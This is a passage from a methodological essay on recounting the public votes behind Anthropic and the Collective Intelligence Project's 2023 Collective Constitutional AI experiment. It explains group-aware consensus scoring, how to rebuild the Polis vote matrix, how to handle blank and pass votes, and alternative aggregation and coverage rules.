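# Reanalyzing public votes on AI behavior under different aggregation rules

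## The original votes and how they were counted

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's votes into one collective result. Majority voting is the most familiar, but there are many others, and the same votes can give different results under different rules. Social choice theory, which took its modern form in the 1950s, is the study of these rules. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of how to combine possibly conflicting preferences into a compromise. The field has become relevant to artificial intelligence because some AI companies have begun to ask members of the public how chatbots should behave, and have to decide how to count their answers.

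In 2023, Anthropic, the company that develops the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organization that works on public input into AI, had about 1,000 Americans vote on rules for a chatbot. They combined the votes using one aggregation rule, turned the result into a "constitution" (a list of written principles), and trained a model on it. They also released the votes, so anyone can do a reanalysis, or rerun, by applying a different aggregation rule to the same votes and seeing whether a different constitution comes out.

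*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which three counting rules pick three different winners from the same ballots. Twenty-three voters rank three options: 4 voters choose the order ABC, 4 choose ACB, 9 choose BCA, 4 choose CAB and 2 choose CBA. The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places (6), and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. The majorities form a cycle (A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8), so the rule discards the narrowest one, A's win over B, and B wins.

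The voters in this example split almost evenly, though, so different rules can easily produce different results. The participants in the 2023 experiment agreed on most things, and a different rule might have changed their constitution a great deal or hardly at all.

### The experiment

Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, a training method in which a grader model compares two possible responses to each prompt in a database and picks the one that better fits a written principle. The model in training learns from these picks. Anthropic's staff had compiled the 58 principles in use at the time, drawing on the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights among other sources. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), its announcement of the experiment, Anthropic acknowledged that this gave developers an outsized role in choosing a model's values. CIP had meanwhile been running "alignment assemblies",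 its name for consultations in which the public helps shape AI development. Constitutional AI appealed to CIP because written principles steer a model directly and the public can understand them.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a research paper with the same title as the announcement, gives the fullest account of the procedure. A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults representative by age, gender, income and geography. Race was not among the criteria because the organizers depended on the company's demographic tools. Two screening questions limited participation to people who had both talked about generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news articles about it in the past four months. The organizers used this filter because pilots without it had brought in spam and off-topic text.

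Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. This seems a bit generous, since having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker condition than having recently discussed generative AI and read about it. It is safer to treat the 1,002 participants as Americans who already took some interest in the subject.

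The vote took place on Polis, an open-source platform on which participants vote on one another's statements. Each statement was a short proposed rule, such as "The AI should tell the truth". Participants saw one statement at a time and answered "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". They did not rank the statements or indicate how strongly they felt. They could add their own statements after 30 votes, a requirement that reduced duplicates and nonsense. Under the instructions, they could stop after 40 votes.

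The organizers supplied 21 seed statements so that the first participants would have something to vote on. Seven drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. Others were potentially controversial, including one that would have the AI put the collective good above individual preferences or rights, and another that would have it put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have materially affected the outcome, because participants contributed so many more statements. But the wording of nine seeds appears in the finished constitution, so about one in eight of its principles comes at least partly from a sentence the organizers chose. These nine include the seeds against racist or sexist remarks, against threats and aggression, and against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. Participants might well have proposed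 the same rules unprompted.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements. CIP moderated them using criteria set in advance, removing statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, as well as requests about what the product could do rather than about values. For example, it removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity because the model had no means of doing so. Where possible, the moderators reworded statements instead of deleting them, for example changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." This left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total. Anthropic conceded that reasonable people could disagree with some of these decisions. Recounting the votes under a different rule cannot undo them, because participants never got to vote properly on the removed statements.

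The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes. That is an average of 38 per person, though Huang and colleagues report 34, one of a few small discrepancies in the published figures. The votes form a matrix with one row per participant and one column for each of the 275 statements. Someone who stopped after 40 votes filled in about a seventh of their row, so most of the matrix is blank.

### Group-aware consensus

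The obvious way to score a statement is by its agree rate, meaning the share of all votes on it that are agree votes. The organizers used a different measure, group-aware consensus (GAC), which is part of Polis. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, set out how it works. An algorithm first sorts the participants into opinion groups, sets of people who voted alike. For each group g and each statement s, one then estimates the probability that a random member of the group agrees:

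P(agree | g, s) = (1 + agree votes in g) / (2 + all votes in g)

The GAC of a statement is the product of these estimates over all the groups. The 2023 experiment had two groups, A and B, so:

GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

The result always lies between 0 and 1. The extra 1 and 2 in the estimate keep it from being extreme when there are few votes. With no votes it is 1/2, and a single agree vote raises it to 2/3 rather than 1. Passes count among "all votes", so a participant who passes because they are unsure lowers the score as much as one who disagrees.

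In an invented example, 98 members of group A and 48 members of group B vote on a statement, P. The total of 146 votes is close to the average per statement if the 38,252 votes were spread over 275 statements. In group A, 89 agree, which gives (1 + 89) / (2 + 98) = 0.90. In group B, 39 agree, which gives (1 + 39) / (2 + 48) = 0.80. The GAC is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. The table shows P beside two other invented statements with the same number of votes.

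| Invented statement | Agree in group A (of 98) | Agree in group B (of 48) | Overall agree rate | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 89 | 39 | 88% | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 |
| Q | 97 | 19 | 79% | 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.39 |
| R | 75 | 37 | 77% | 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58 |

A plain count ranks Q above R because 116 people agree with Q and 112 agree with R. GAC ranks R well above Q because fewer than half of the voters in group B agree with Q.

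Reversals of this kind are why Huang and colleagues used GAC. They wanted some protection against the "tyranny of the majority", in which a large group gets its way over a small group's objections. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that documents Polis, says on its page *Group Informed Consensus* that one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score down even if every other group supports it unanimously. Statements with 70–80% support in all groups tend to score higher than statements that a couple of large groups favor.

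The drawback of this protection is that votes no longer carry equal weight. One more agree vote in group B would raise P from 0.72 to 0.738, while one more in group A would raise it only to 0.728. Whether this seems fair probably depends on whether the groups reflect real, lasting differences of opinion or are mostly a product of the algorithm. The Computational Democracy Project itself warns that the scores can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

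In the released picture of the two groups, A has 708 members and B has 386. These add up to more than 1,002 because the picture shows the data before the organizers removed invalid participants. Over the 275 statements, GAC ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. Huang and colleagues also computed a polarization index, which is 1 minus the absolute difference between the shares of agree and disagree votes. It is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when the two sides are equal. The median was 0.25. If nobody passed, that would be a split of 87.5% to 12.5%, so on a typical statement one side was far larger than the other.

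### From scores to 75 principles

GAC ranks the statements but does not determine how many of them belong in a constitution, so the organizers matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing one. They counted 95 distinct ideas in its 58 principles, some of which contained several ideas while others repeated each other. Two people then separately broke the public statements down into ideas and settled their differences by discussion. The organizers added statements in order, starting from the highest GAC, until they had 95 ideas. The last statement included had a GAC of about 0.723.

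So 0.723 was simply the score at which the list stopped, and nobody had chosen it beforehand as a sufficient level of consensus. A threshold rule accepts everything above a fixed score, while a top-k rule accepts the k best-scoring items. The organizers used something close to a top-k rule, with k counted in ideas instead of statements. They did this because they had not modified their training method for the new constitution and expected it to be more likely to work on a text of familiar length and density. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for the cutoff.

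The cutoff was still demanding. Because neither factor in the product can exceed 1, a statement needed an estimated agreement of at least 72.3% in both groups, or about 85% in each if support was equal. The median statement scored 0.70, so fewer than half of the 275 statements got in. The invented statement P, which 88% of all voters agreed with, would also have missed the cutoff, though one more agree vote from either group would have been enough to admit it.

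Some of the real statements that failed had little support anywhere, such as "AI should be an ordained minister" and "AI should have emotion". Others failed because the groups did not agree on them, including the two seed statements about collective good and individual liberty. As a result, the constitution has no rule on which should come first.

Three people then merged statements that expressed similar ideas, such as "AI should be easily understandable" and "The ai should give clear and concise answers". This kept an idea from gaining extra weight just because several participants had submitted it, but Anthropic said it was unsure about the decision, since keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better. Finally, the organizers reworded each statement as a training instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

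The outcome was a public constitution of 75 principles. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists them next to the company's own 58. About half of the concepts overlap. The public principles emphasize objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and they more often describe behavior to encourage than behavior to avoid.

### What another count could change

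Anthropic and CIP trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard benchmark, especially for disability. None of the tests directly measured how closely either model followed its principles.

*The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that Anthropic added one principle from the experiment's public input to Claude's constitution, asking the model to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic has since replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains its reasons, and Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company expects this text to evolve too. A rerun of the 2023 votes therefore has no bearing on what Claude's current constitution contains,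 but it can reveal more about the method, which other organizers may want to copy.

Huang and colleagues listed the choice of aggregation method, along with the merging and rewording, among the decisions that give researchers latitude and might threaten the validity of the result. They suggested that future work conduct "sensitivity analyses on methodological choices". As alternatives, they mentioned keeping every statement and sampling the higher-scoring ones more often in training, setting a different threshold, and matching the number of principles in Anthropic's constitution (58) instead of the number of ideas (95). Apart from a passing mention of "another metric" for the weights, all of these keep GAC and change only what happens after the scoring.

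A rerun can also replace the score itself. It applies a different rule to the same participants, 275 statements and recorded votes, then compares the results with the statements the organizers selected. The new rule could count agree votes without regard to groups, subtract disagree votes from agree votes, or draw the groups differently. GAC scores each statement separately, but a rule could instead choose a set of statements so that every sizable part of the public supports at least one of them.

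No one appears to have published a full rerun of these votes under the main alternative rules. Recounting them requires only the released data and an ordinary computer. Training a model on the resulting constitution is much harder. Anthropic reported that even its research team might not have managed it without close help from the method's inventors. For most outsiders, it is therefore more practical to study which statements would enter or leave the constitution under a different rule.

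## Which vote records are public and how to rebuild the matrix

Which aggregation rules a study can apply depends on how detailed the published votes are. Totals for each statement are enough for a majority count, and separate totals for each opinion group are enough for GAC. But a rule that picks a set of statements to cover as many people as possible needs the whole vote matrix, because it depends on who agreed with which statements. Of the AI consultations described below, only Collective Constitutional AI has a confirmed release of individual votes.

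### What the organizers released

Huang and colleagues shared the anonymized votes in a GitHub repository, along with their calculation of the opinion groups and the code notebook they used to create the constitution. They say in Anthropic's announcement that the repository includes the code and data from both before and after cleaning, when they removed invalid participants and statements. A reanalyst can therefore check how much their choices in cleaning mattered.

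In June 2023, CIP ran an assembly on AI risks with OpenAI, which agreed to consider and respond to the results. The assembly had 1,000 American participants, who contributed 44 of its 136 statements. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants saw two statements at a time, each describing a way to make AI safe for the public, and picked the one they preferred. They never voted on whether they agreed with a statement. Each statement's score came from its ratio of wins to losses. *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by Citizens Foundation, the organization behind the platform, describes the same format.

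Someone who picks one statement over another may support both or neither, so GAC and other rules that count agree votes cannot run on these data. However, pairwise choices show which of two popular statements people care about more, which Polis votes do not.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* also covers an assembly that fed into a Taiwanese event called the Ideathon, and another with Creative Commons, which publishes widely used copyright licenses. Other organizers have used Deliberative Polling, which measures people's opinions before and after they discuss a topic. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, covers a forum on how chatbots should interact with people. The lab has also published the results of a deliberation on Colorado's AI law.

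| Consultation | Participants | Form of the answers | Confirmed as public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 Americans | Agree, disagree or pass | Individual votes, code, separate demographics |
| AI risks, with OpenAI | 1,000 Americans | Choice between two statements | Statement scores, roundtable transcript |
| Taiwan, for the Ideathon | Unclear | Unclear | No vote data |
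| Creative Commons | Unclear | Unclear | Full report |
| Meta Community Forum | 1,545 people in four countries | Opinions before and after discussion | Analysis of results |
| Colorado's AI law | 254 people, plus 340 in control groups | Opinions compared with control groups | Final report, briefing materials |

Some of these organizers may have released more than the table shows, or may share votes on request. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, notes that Polis conversations have no public index, so he searched the web for them and obtained usable data from 271. Votes from another AI consultation could well be online but unlisted.

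Votes on other topics are much easier to find. *Datasets*, the documentation of an open-source tool for loading Polis data, lists 25 conversations, from a 2015 consultation on Uber in Taiwan to votes on Japanese election issues in January 2026. None is about AI, but they are useful for testing code and for checking whether a result is specific to the chatbot votes.

Some of these releases also include the agree, disagree and pass counts within each opinion group. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) used such counts from four conversations without working out the groups again. The counts would be enough for GAC, but not for the rules that need the whole matrix.

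### From the exported files to a matrix

The organizers of the 2023 experiment used a modified version of Polis, so their files may differ a little from the standard ones. The Computational Democracy Project's *Export* describes the standard files, in which statements go by the name of "comments":

- The votes file has one row per vote, with the voter, the statement, the time and the vote itself.
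- The comments file has one row per statement, with its text, its author and its moderation status (1 for allowed, -1 for rejected, 0 for neither).
- The participants file has one row per participant, with their opinion group and a column for each statement. In these columns, 1 means agree, -1 disagree and 0 pass. A blank means that the participant did not vote on the statement.
- A summary file gives the topic and the numbers of voters and groups.

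The participants file is therefore already a vote matrix. Rebuilding the matrix from the votes file is still worthwhile because it makes each cleaning step visible and easy to change. Comparing the two versions can also help catch mistakes.

The first step is to keep only each participant's latest vote on each statement. Suppose participant 12 agrees with statement 5 at 10:02 and switches to disagree at 10:04. The votes file has a row for each vote, but the matrix should have a single -1. The tool documented in *Datasets* keeps the latest vote by sorting the votes by time. It can also discard all votes after a chosen date, which matters for some other conversations whose pages stayed open long after the event. In 24 of the 119 conversations that Gelauff analyzed most closely, stray votes extended the record past 1,000 days.

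Gelauff also notes that the Polis database stores agree as -1 and disagree as 1, while the export reverses the signs. Anyone who takes votes directly from the database but follows the export's documentation will therefore count every agree vote as a disagree vote.

The next step is to remove the columns for rejected statements. If the organizers chose strict moderation, participants saw only approved statements, so the columns for statements with status 0 should be removed too. Under permissive moderation, participants could vote on those statements, so their columns should stay. In the 2023 data, the correct choice should leave 275 columns.

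Some Polis conversations also include "meta-statements", which are about the participant rather than the topic, such as "I currently own a cat". Polis ignores them when forming groups, but the standard export does not mark them, and the developers of the loading tool had to get this information separately for some conversations. None of the organizers' 21 seed statements was a meta-statement, so this is probably not a problem for the chatbot votes.

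The last step is to remove invalid participants. For the 2023 votes, the released code contains the criteria. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025), a study of 18 Polis datasets, instead removed everyone who had not agreed with any statement, because no selection could satisfy them. That makes sense if the aim is to give as many people as possible something they agree with. In a majority count, it would delete genuine disagree votes and make statements look more popular than they were.

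Polis assigns people to groups only if they have voted on at least seven statements, or on every available statement if there were fewer than seven. In the 18 datasets, often up to a third of voters had responded to only one statement. Such people have no group, so their votes count in a plain majority but not in GAC. A comparison of the two rules should use the same participants for both, because otherwise part of the difference in results could come from who was included.

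### Reproducing the published scores

Before trying a new rule, a reanalyst should check that the original rule reproduces the published results, starting with the size of the matrix. The published figures for that size are not quite consistent.

The released picture of the opinion groups predates the cleaning and has 1,094 people, 92 more than the final sample. The difference may not be trivial for the smaller group, B, although Anthropic said the final numbers "differ slightly". If all 92 came from B, it would shrink from 386 people to 294 and, at the average rate of voting, lose about 13 of its 54 votes on a typical statement. The published accounts do not give the sizes of the groups after cleaning, so they have to come from the released data.

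The reported average of 34 votes per person is also odd, since 38,252 votes from 1,002 people would average 38.2. The organizers may have divided by the 1,127 submitted statements instead, which gives 33.9. Or the 38,252 votes may be from the raw data, before the organizers removed anyone. In that case, any number of participants from 1,109 to 1,141 would give an average that rounds to 34. This would fit with the 1,094 people in the picture, since Polis leaves out those with very few votes. If the second explanation is right, the cleaned matrix should contain fewer than 38,252 votes, so a lower total would not be a sign of error.

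People needed 30 votes to add a statement and 40 to finish the survey, but neither minimum is a good test of who was a valid participant. The average number of recorded votes per person is below 40 on either calculation, so some people must have fewer than 40. They may have left early or voted on statements that the moderators later rejected.

The next check is the polarization index, which compares the shares of agree and disagree votes. Its median should be 0.25. Huang and colleagues also multiplied the index by the share of votes that were not passes, and the median of this adjusted version should be 0.23. Neither number depends on the opinion groups, so if both match, the matrix is probably sound and any remaining problem is likely to be in the groups. However, this check would not detect a reversal of agree and disagree, because that leaves the index unchanged.

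Then comes GAC itself, which should have a mean of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. Several mistakes would produce recognizable errors:

- If agree and disagree are the wrong way round, popular statements will have very low scores.
- If the code treats blanks as passes, nearly all scores will collapse. The average statement has about 139 votes from 1,002 participants, so even with unanimous agreement it would score only about 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.02.
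- If the code drops passes, scores will be too high. Suppose that 8 of group A's 98 votes and 4 of group B's 48 votes on the invented statement P were passes. Without them, its GAC would be 90/92 × 40/46 = 0.85 instead of 0.72, well above the cutoff of 0.723.
- If the code uses the plain share of agree votes, without the added 1 and 2, most scores will be slightly too high. P would get 89/98 × 39/48 = 0.74, which is also enough to get in.

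The mean and median could still be correct by chance, so individual statements are worth checking too. "The AI should tell the truth" should score above 0.723 because it contributed to a principle in the constitution. "AI should have emotion" and the two seed statements about collective good and individual liberty should score below 0.723.

The announcement and the paper describe slightly different selection rules. According to the announcement, the organizers kept statements that passed a threshold of consensus within both groups, while in the paper they ranked statements by the product of the two groups' estimated agreement (GAC). A statement with estimated agreement of 0.95 in one group and 0.77 in the other has a GAC of 0.73, so it passes the paper's cutoff but would fail a threshold of 0.8 in each group. A statement with 0.82 in both groups would pass that threshold but fail the cutoff,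 because its GAC is 0.67. The paper is much more detailed, so its rule is the one to reproduce.

If the polarization figures match but the GAC scores do not, a reanalyst should use the group labels from the released data, because rerunning Polis's grouping method may give different groups.

### What the records leave out

The organizers released the participants' demographics in a separate file, and neither the paper nor the announcement explains how to link it to the votes. They chose not to analyze the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly to avoid claiming that the results represented particular groups. A rerun can therefore show that a new rule is better for group B, but not whether B's members are older, poorer or more rural than A's. It also cannot reweight the votes to correct for the people removed in the cleaning.

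The votes also do not show how strongly people felt, though other formats can. OpenAI reports that Inclusive.AI, one of the teams it funded to experiment with public input, had people distribute voting tokens across many statements. Many of the other teams presented only the share of participants who supported each statement.

Polis data can include votes on statements that the moderators rejected, and Gelauff counted 180,944 such votes in his collection. Of these, 11% were agree votes that Polis automatically records for each statement's author. The rest came from people who saw a statement before the moderators rejected it, which depends on how the organizers set up moderation. The raw 2023 data may therefore contain a few votes on some removed statements and only the author's vote on others.

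In Gelauff's collection, rejected statements with at least ten votes from other people had 9.3 percentage points less agreement than comparable statements in the same conversations, mostly because more people passed on them. This suggests many of the statements removed in 2023 would not have scored very well. But a duplicate of a popular rule would probably have been about as popular as the original.

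## Handling votes that were never cast

Even a correctly rebuilt matrix is mostly blank. With 1,002 participants and 275 statements, it has 275,550 cells. The 38,252 votes fill 13.9% of them, about 139 per statement, and leave 237,298 empty. The filled share is lower if some of these votes belong to participants or statements that the organizers removed.

Every aggregation rule has to handle missing votes somehow, even if only by ignoring them. They cause the least trouble for rules that score statements one at a time, because the 139 votes on a typical statement are a reasonable sample. Rules that choose a set of statements have much less data to use, because few people voted on the same statements. If Polis had shown statements at random, only about 19 of the 1,002 participants would have voted on both statements in a typical pair, and only two or three would have voted on all three in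 a typical trio.

### Why the blanks are not random

If chance alone had produced the blanks, the people who voted on a statement would be a random sample of all participants. Statisticians call such data "missing completely at random". Data are "missing at random" if the blanks depend only on recorded information, such as when someone arrived, which an analyst can try to adjust for. The hardest case is data "missing not at random", where the blanks depend on the unknown votes themselves, for example because people avoid statements on which they hold unpopular views.

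Polis participants cannot choose which statement comes next, so they can leave at most one unanswered per visit, by quitting when it appears. If everyone visited once, that would explain about 1,000 of the 237,298 blanks in the 2023 vote. Nearly all the other blanks are for statements that Polis never showed the participant.

Polis does not choose statements evenly, however. Gelauff took the formula for a statement's priority from the source code. If A people have agreed with the statement, P have passed and S have voted in total, then:

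a = (A + 1) / (S + 2)

p = (P + 1) / (S + 2)

priority = [(1 − p) × (E + 1) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

E measures how strongly the statement separates participants on Polis's map of opinions. The last factor is a bonus for new statements. It starts at 9, falls to 3 after ten votes and then approaches 1. Polis picks the next statement at random, with probability proportional to its priority.

With ten votes each and the same E, a statement that everyone agreed with has 121 times the priority of one that everyone disagreed with. If the first four voters agree with one new statement and pass on another, the first has 625 times the priority. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* says frequent passes suggest unclear or irrelevant wording, but mentions a debate about whether people also pass on expert opinions because of their technical language.

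Gelauff found that Polis showed statements with equal probability until January 2018 and again, because of a bug, from March 2025 to July 2026. The 2023 vote falls between these periods, so Polis probably used weights that made some statements more likely to be shown than others, unless the organizers changed the weights in their modified version of Polis.

The weights are the same for every participant, so they mainly affect how many people vote on a statement, not which people. But if a statement's first few voters happen to pass, it may rarely be shown again, leaving few later voters to correct its score. A statement that does well early by chance keeps being shown until its score settles. Low scores based on few votes are therefore less trustworthy than high scores based on many.

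Timing can also affect who votes on a statement, because participants added statements throughout the process and only people who arrived later could see the late ones. If early and late arrivals had different opinions, perhaps because the survey company found some kinds of people sooner than others, the scores of early and late statements are not quite comparable. Rewording may have added to the problem. Gelauff notes that organizers cannot edit a statement in Polis, so they have to reject it and submit a replacement. The statement about sexual harassment that the 2023 moderators reworded may therefore have started again with no votes.

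There is also a small problem of the opposite kind, because statements' authors are automatically counted as agreeing with them, though they never cast those votes. Gelauff predicted authors' opinions of their own statements from their other votes, and predicted disagreement for 18.5% of the 6,980 statements he could score. These predictions are rough, and people may well submit statements they do not support to see what others think. One automatic vote hardly matters among 139, but it matters for a late statement with only five.

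### Passes are answers

A pass differs from a blank because the participant saw the statement and chose neither to agree nor disagree. They may have been unsure, indifferent or confused by the wording. Counting a pass as disagreement overstates opposition. Treating it as a blank amounts to assuming that this person would have voted like everyone else, although they had the chance to agree and did not.

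For a rule that measures support, the best default is probably to keep passes in the total, as GAC does. A rule that subtracts disagree votes from agree votes can count a pass as 0. Either way, the code has to keep passes separate from blanks.

### Ways to treat a blank

The most common approach is to leave out blanks, as the plain agree rate does. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) describes Polis's basic list of popular statements as a ranking by support among the participants who were shown each one. This method assumes that people who didn't vote on a statement would have voted like those who did, which is fairly reasonable for a statement with 139 votes but not for one with very few. For example, a statement with 4 agree votes out of 4 scores 100% and ranks above one with 125 out of 139, which scores 90%.

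Smoothing reduces this problem. Adding 1 to the agree votes and 2 to the total, as GAC does within each group, changes these scores to 83% and 89% and reverses their order. But smoothing also puts late statements at a disadvantage when they start. In the 2023 count, a statement with the same number of votes in both groups needed at least five from each to reach the 0.723 cutoff, even if every voter agreed. With four from each, it would have scored only 5/6 × 5/6 = 0.69.

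Another option is to drop statements with too few votes. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* did this for part of its analysis, keeping only statements that at least 20% of each of two groups had responded to, counting passes as responses. This filter would be too strict for the 2023 data, where the average statement has votes from 14% of participants.

A reanalyst can also count every blank as disapproval, so that a statement's score is its number of agree votes divided by all 1,002 participants. This favors statements that more people saw. A statement that 200 people saw and 70% liked gets 140 approvals, while one that 100 people saw and 95% liked gets 95. Since Polis shows popular statements more often, the rule also magnifies any early lead. *Ranking with Confidence* (2026) objects to a similar practice in ranked voting, where counters often treat unranked candidates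 as tied for last. The practice counts neutrality or lack of knowledge as disapproval, and under the Borda count it penalizes the unranked candidates.

Imputation fills the blanks with predicted votes. The simplest version gives every blank the statement's average vote, as Polis does before it forms opinion groups. Other versions use the votes of similar voters. To complete a partial ranking, *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) finds ballots that begin with the same candidates in the same order, picks one at random, copies its next choice, and repeats until the ranking is complete.

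Matrix factorization, a more flexible method, gives each participant and each statement a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the results approximates the recorded votes. The same calculation predicts each missing vote. A language model can instead predict votes from the wording of a statement and the participant's other answers, which helps with statements added late that have few votes. However, its predictions may reflect what it has learned about Americans in general more than what these participants think. That would be a problem for a constitution meant to convey the public's views to a language model.

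The usual test of imputation is to hide some recorded votes and see how often the method predicts them correctly. For the 2023 data, this test could easily make a method look better than it is. Around 85% of voters gave the same answer on a typical statement, so always guessing the most common answer would be right about 85% of the time. Dissenting votes are harder to predict, and a method that misses them will make the public look more united than it is. The hidden votes also come from statements Polis selected to show, so predicting them well does not guarantee accuracy on votes that were never cast.

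Some methods also model why votes are missing. *Computational Efficient and Minimax Optimal Nonignorable Matrix Completion* (2025) did this for the votes of 139 US senators on 1,648 bills, and reduced three measures of ranking error by 2–7% compared with the best alternative. But the senators' vote matrix was about 70% full, compared with 14% for the chatbot votes.

The most cautious approach is to calculate the best and worst cases. If 125 of a statement's 139 voters agreed, its support among all 1,002 participants is 12% if everyone else would have disagreed and 99% if everyone else would have agreed. These bounds are certain to be correct, but they are far too wide to rank typical statements. They narrow to 86% and 94% under the modest assumption that the agree rate among people who never voted on the statement is within 5 percentage points of the rate among those who did. The reanalyst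 can then increase the 5-point margin and see when the selection changes.

### A small example

In this invented example, seven people vote on three statements, and the rule can select only one. Statement Y arrived late, so the first four participants never saw it.

| Participant | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree | | Agree |
| 2 | Agree | | Agree |
| 3 | Agree | | Pass |
| 4 | Disagree | | Agree |
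| 5 | Agree | Agree | |
| 6 | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| 7 | | Agree | |

The matrix is two-thirds full, much fuller than the real one, and still each of the three statements wins under at least one treatment.

| Treatment | X | Y | Z | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree rate among votes cast | 5/6 = 83% | 3/3 = 100% | 4/5 = 80% | Y |
| Smoothed agree rate | 6/8 = 75% | 4/5 = 80% | 5/7 = 71% | Y |
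| Smoothed, with passes as blanks | 6/8 = 75% | 4/5 = 80% | 5/6 = 83% | Z |
| Blanks as disapproval | 5/7 = 71% | 3/7 = 43% | 4/7 = 57% | X |
| Worst to best case | 71–86% | 43–100% | 57–86% | Any of them |

Imputing the missing votes would not settle the matter. Only participants 5 and 6 voted on both X and Y, and they agreed with both, so the data give no indication of how participant 4, who disagreed with X, would have voted on Y.

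For rules that score statements separately, the smoothed agree rate with passes included in the total is probably the best main analysis of the 2023 votes, since it is closest to what the organizers did. Counting blanks as disapproval is still a useful check. A statement that drops out only when blanks are counted this way probably does so because few people saw it.

### Blanks as disapproval in 18 Polis conversations

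Rules that choose a set of statements usually need a complete matrix of votes. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, by Lindeboom, Brehm and colleagues, shows what happens when every missing vote counts as disapproval. The aim was to choose statements so that as many participants as possible agree with at least one. The share who do is called the selection's coverage, or Chamberlin–Courant score.

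In the 18 conversations, participants saw 18.2% of the statements on average. Of their responses, 56.3% were approvals, 27.3% disapprovals and 16.4% neutral. Lindeboom and colleagues changed all neutral votes and blanks to disapprovals. They did not extrapolate from the recorded votes because Polis does not choose statements evenly, and many people vote only once while a few vote hundreds of times. Extrapolation would also have made the task trivial, since most recorded votes are approvals, so almost any selection would have covered nearly everyone.

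Lindeboom and colleagues count missing votes as disapprovals. This gives a worst case, because changing a disapproval to an approval can never reduce coverage. True coverage must therefore be at least as high as the measured figure, provided the recorded approvals are genuine. But they point out that the worst case can't settle comparisons between algorithms, since one algorithm might do better than another on the worst-case matrix and worse on the true one.

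They tested two algorithms of their own, each choosing eight statements. The greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the statement that covers the most people not yet covered. The local search algorithm starts with an arbitrary selection and swaps statements as long as the improvement is large enough. Both covered about 80% of participants on average. The better of the two scored 6.3% higher than approval voting, which takes the eight most popular statements, and 8.6% higher than a version of Proportional Approval Voting. On 100 simulated elections, where coverage was already close to complete, the advantages were only 1.3% and 0.67%.

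Lindeboom and colleagues then tested the algorithms with some answers in the completed matrix hidden, wrong, or both. When participants answered about 20 statements on average, coverage was still 85–95% of what the same algorithms achieved with the whole matrix. When participants answered every statement and 10% of their answers were wrong, coverage was 95–97% of that level. With both problems, it fell to 70–80%, but it recovered to 85–95% when participants answered about five times as many statements.

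This seems encouraging for the 2023 data, which have 38 votes per person, but a rerun can use only the answers Polis collected. The algorithms in the study chose which statements to ask about next, and always included the ones already selected to identify who was still uncovered.

The worst-case assumption also limits how much coverage is possible with the 2023 votes. If Polis had shown statements at random, about 30% of participants would not have voted on any of eight typical statements, so coverage could not exceed about 70% even if everyone agreed with every statement they saw.

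Lindeboom and colleagues also removed statements that more than half of voters approved, because these made high coverage too easy to achieve. This step would not suit a constitution, because applying it to the 2023 agree rates among those who voted would delete every statement that made it into the public constitution.

### What incomplete votes can prove

Analysts can sometimes reach a firm conclusion without filling in the missing votes. In *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information*, Imber, Israel and colleagues (2021) sort the statements for each voter into approved, disapproved and unknown. A completion marks every unknown as either approved or disapproved. A selection is a "possible" winner if it wins in at least one completion and a "necessary" winner if it wins in all of them. In the example above, X, Y and Z are all possible winners under approval voting, but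 none is a necessary winner.

They apply the same idea to justified representation (JR), a minimum standard of fairness to groups. Suppose n voters choose k statements. JR requires that whenever at least n/k voters all approve the same statement, at least one of them approves a selected statement. For 1,002 participants and 75 statements, n/k is 13.4, so JR would apply to any 14 people who approve the same statement.

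With 237,298 blanks, nobody could check every completion. Imber and colleagues prove that one completion is enough for each question:

- To see whether a selection possibly satisfies JR, fill the blanks in its favor. Voters with a selected statement among their unknowns approve all their unknowns, and other voters approve none of theirs.
- To see whether it necessarily satisfies JR, fill the blanks against it. All voters approve their unknown statements that the rule did not select and disapprove those that it did.

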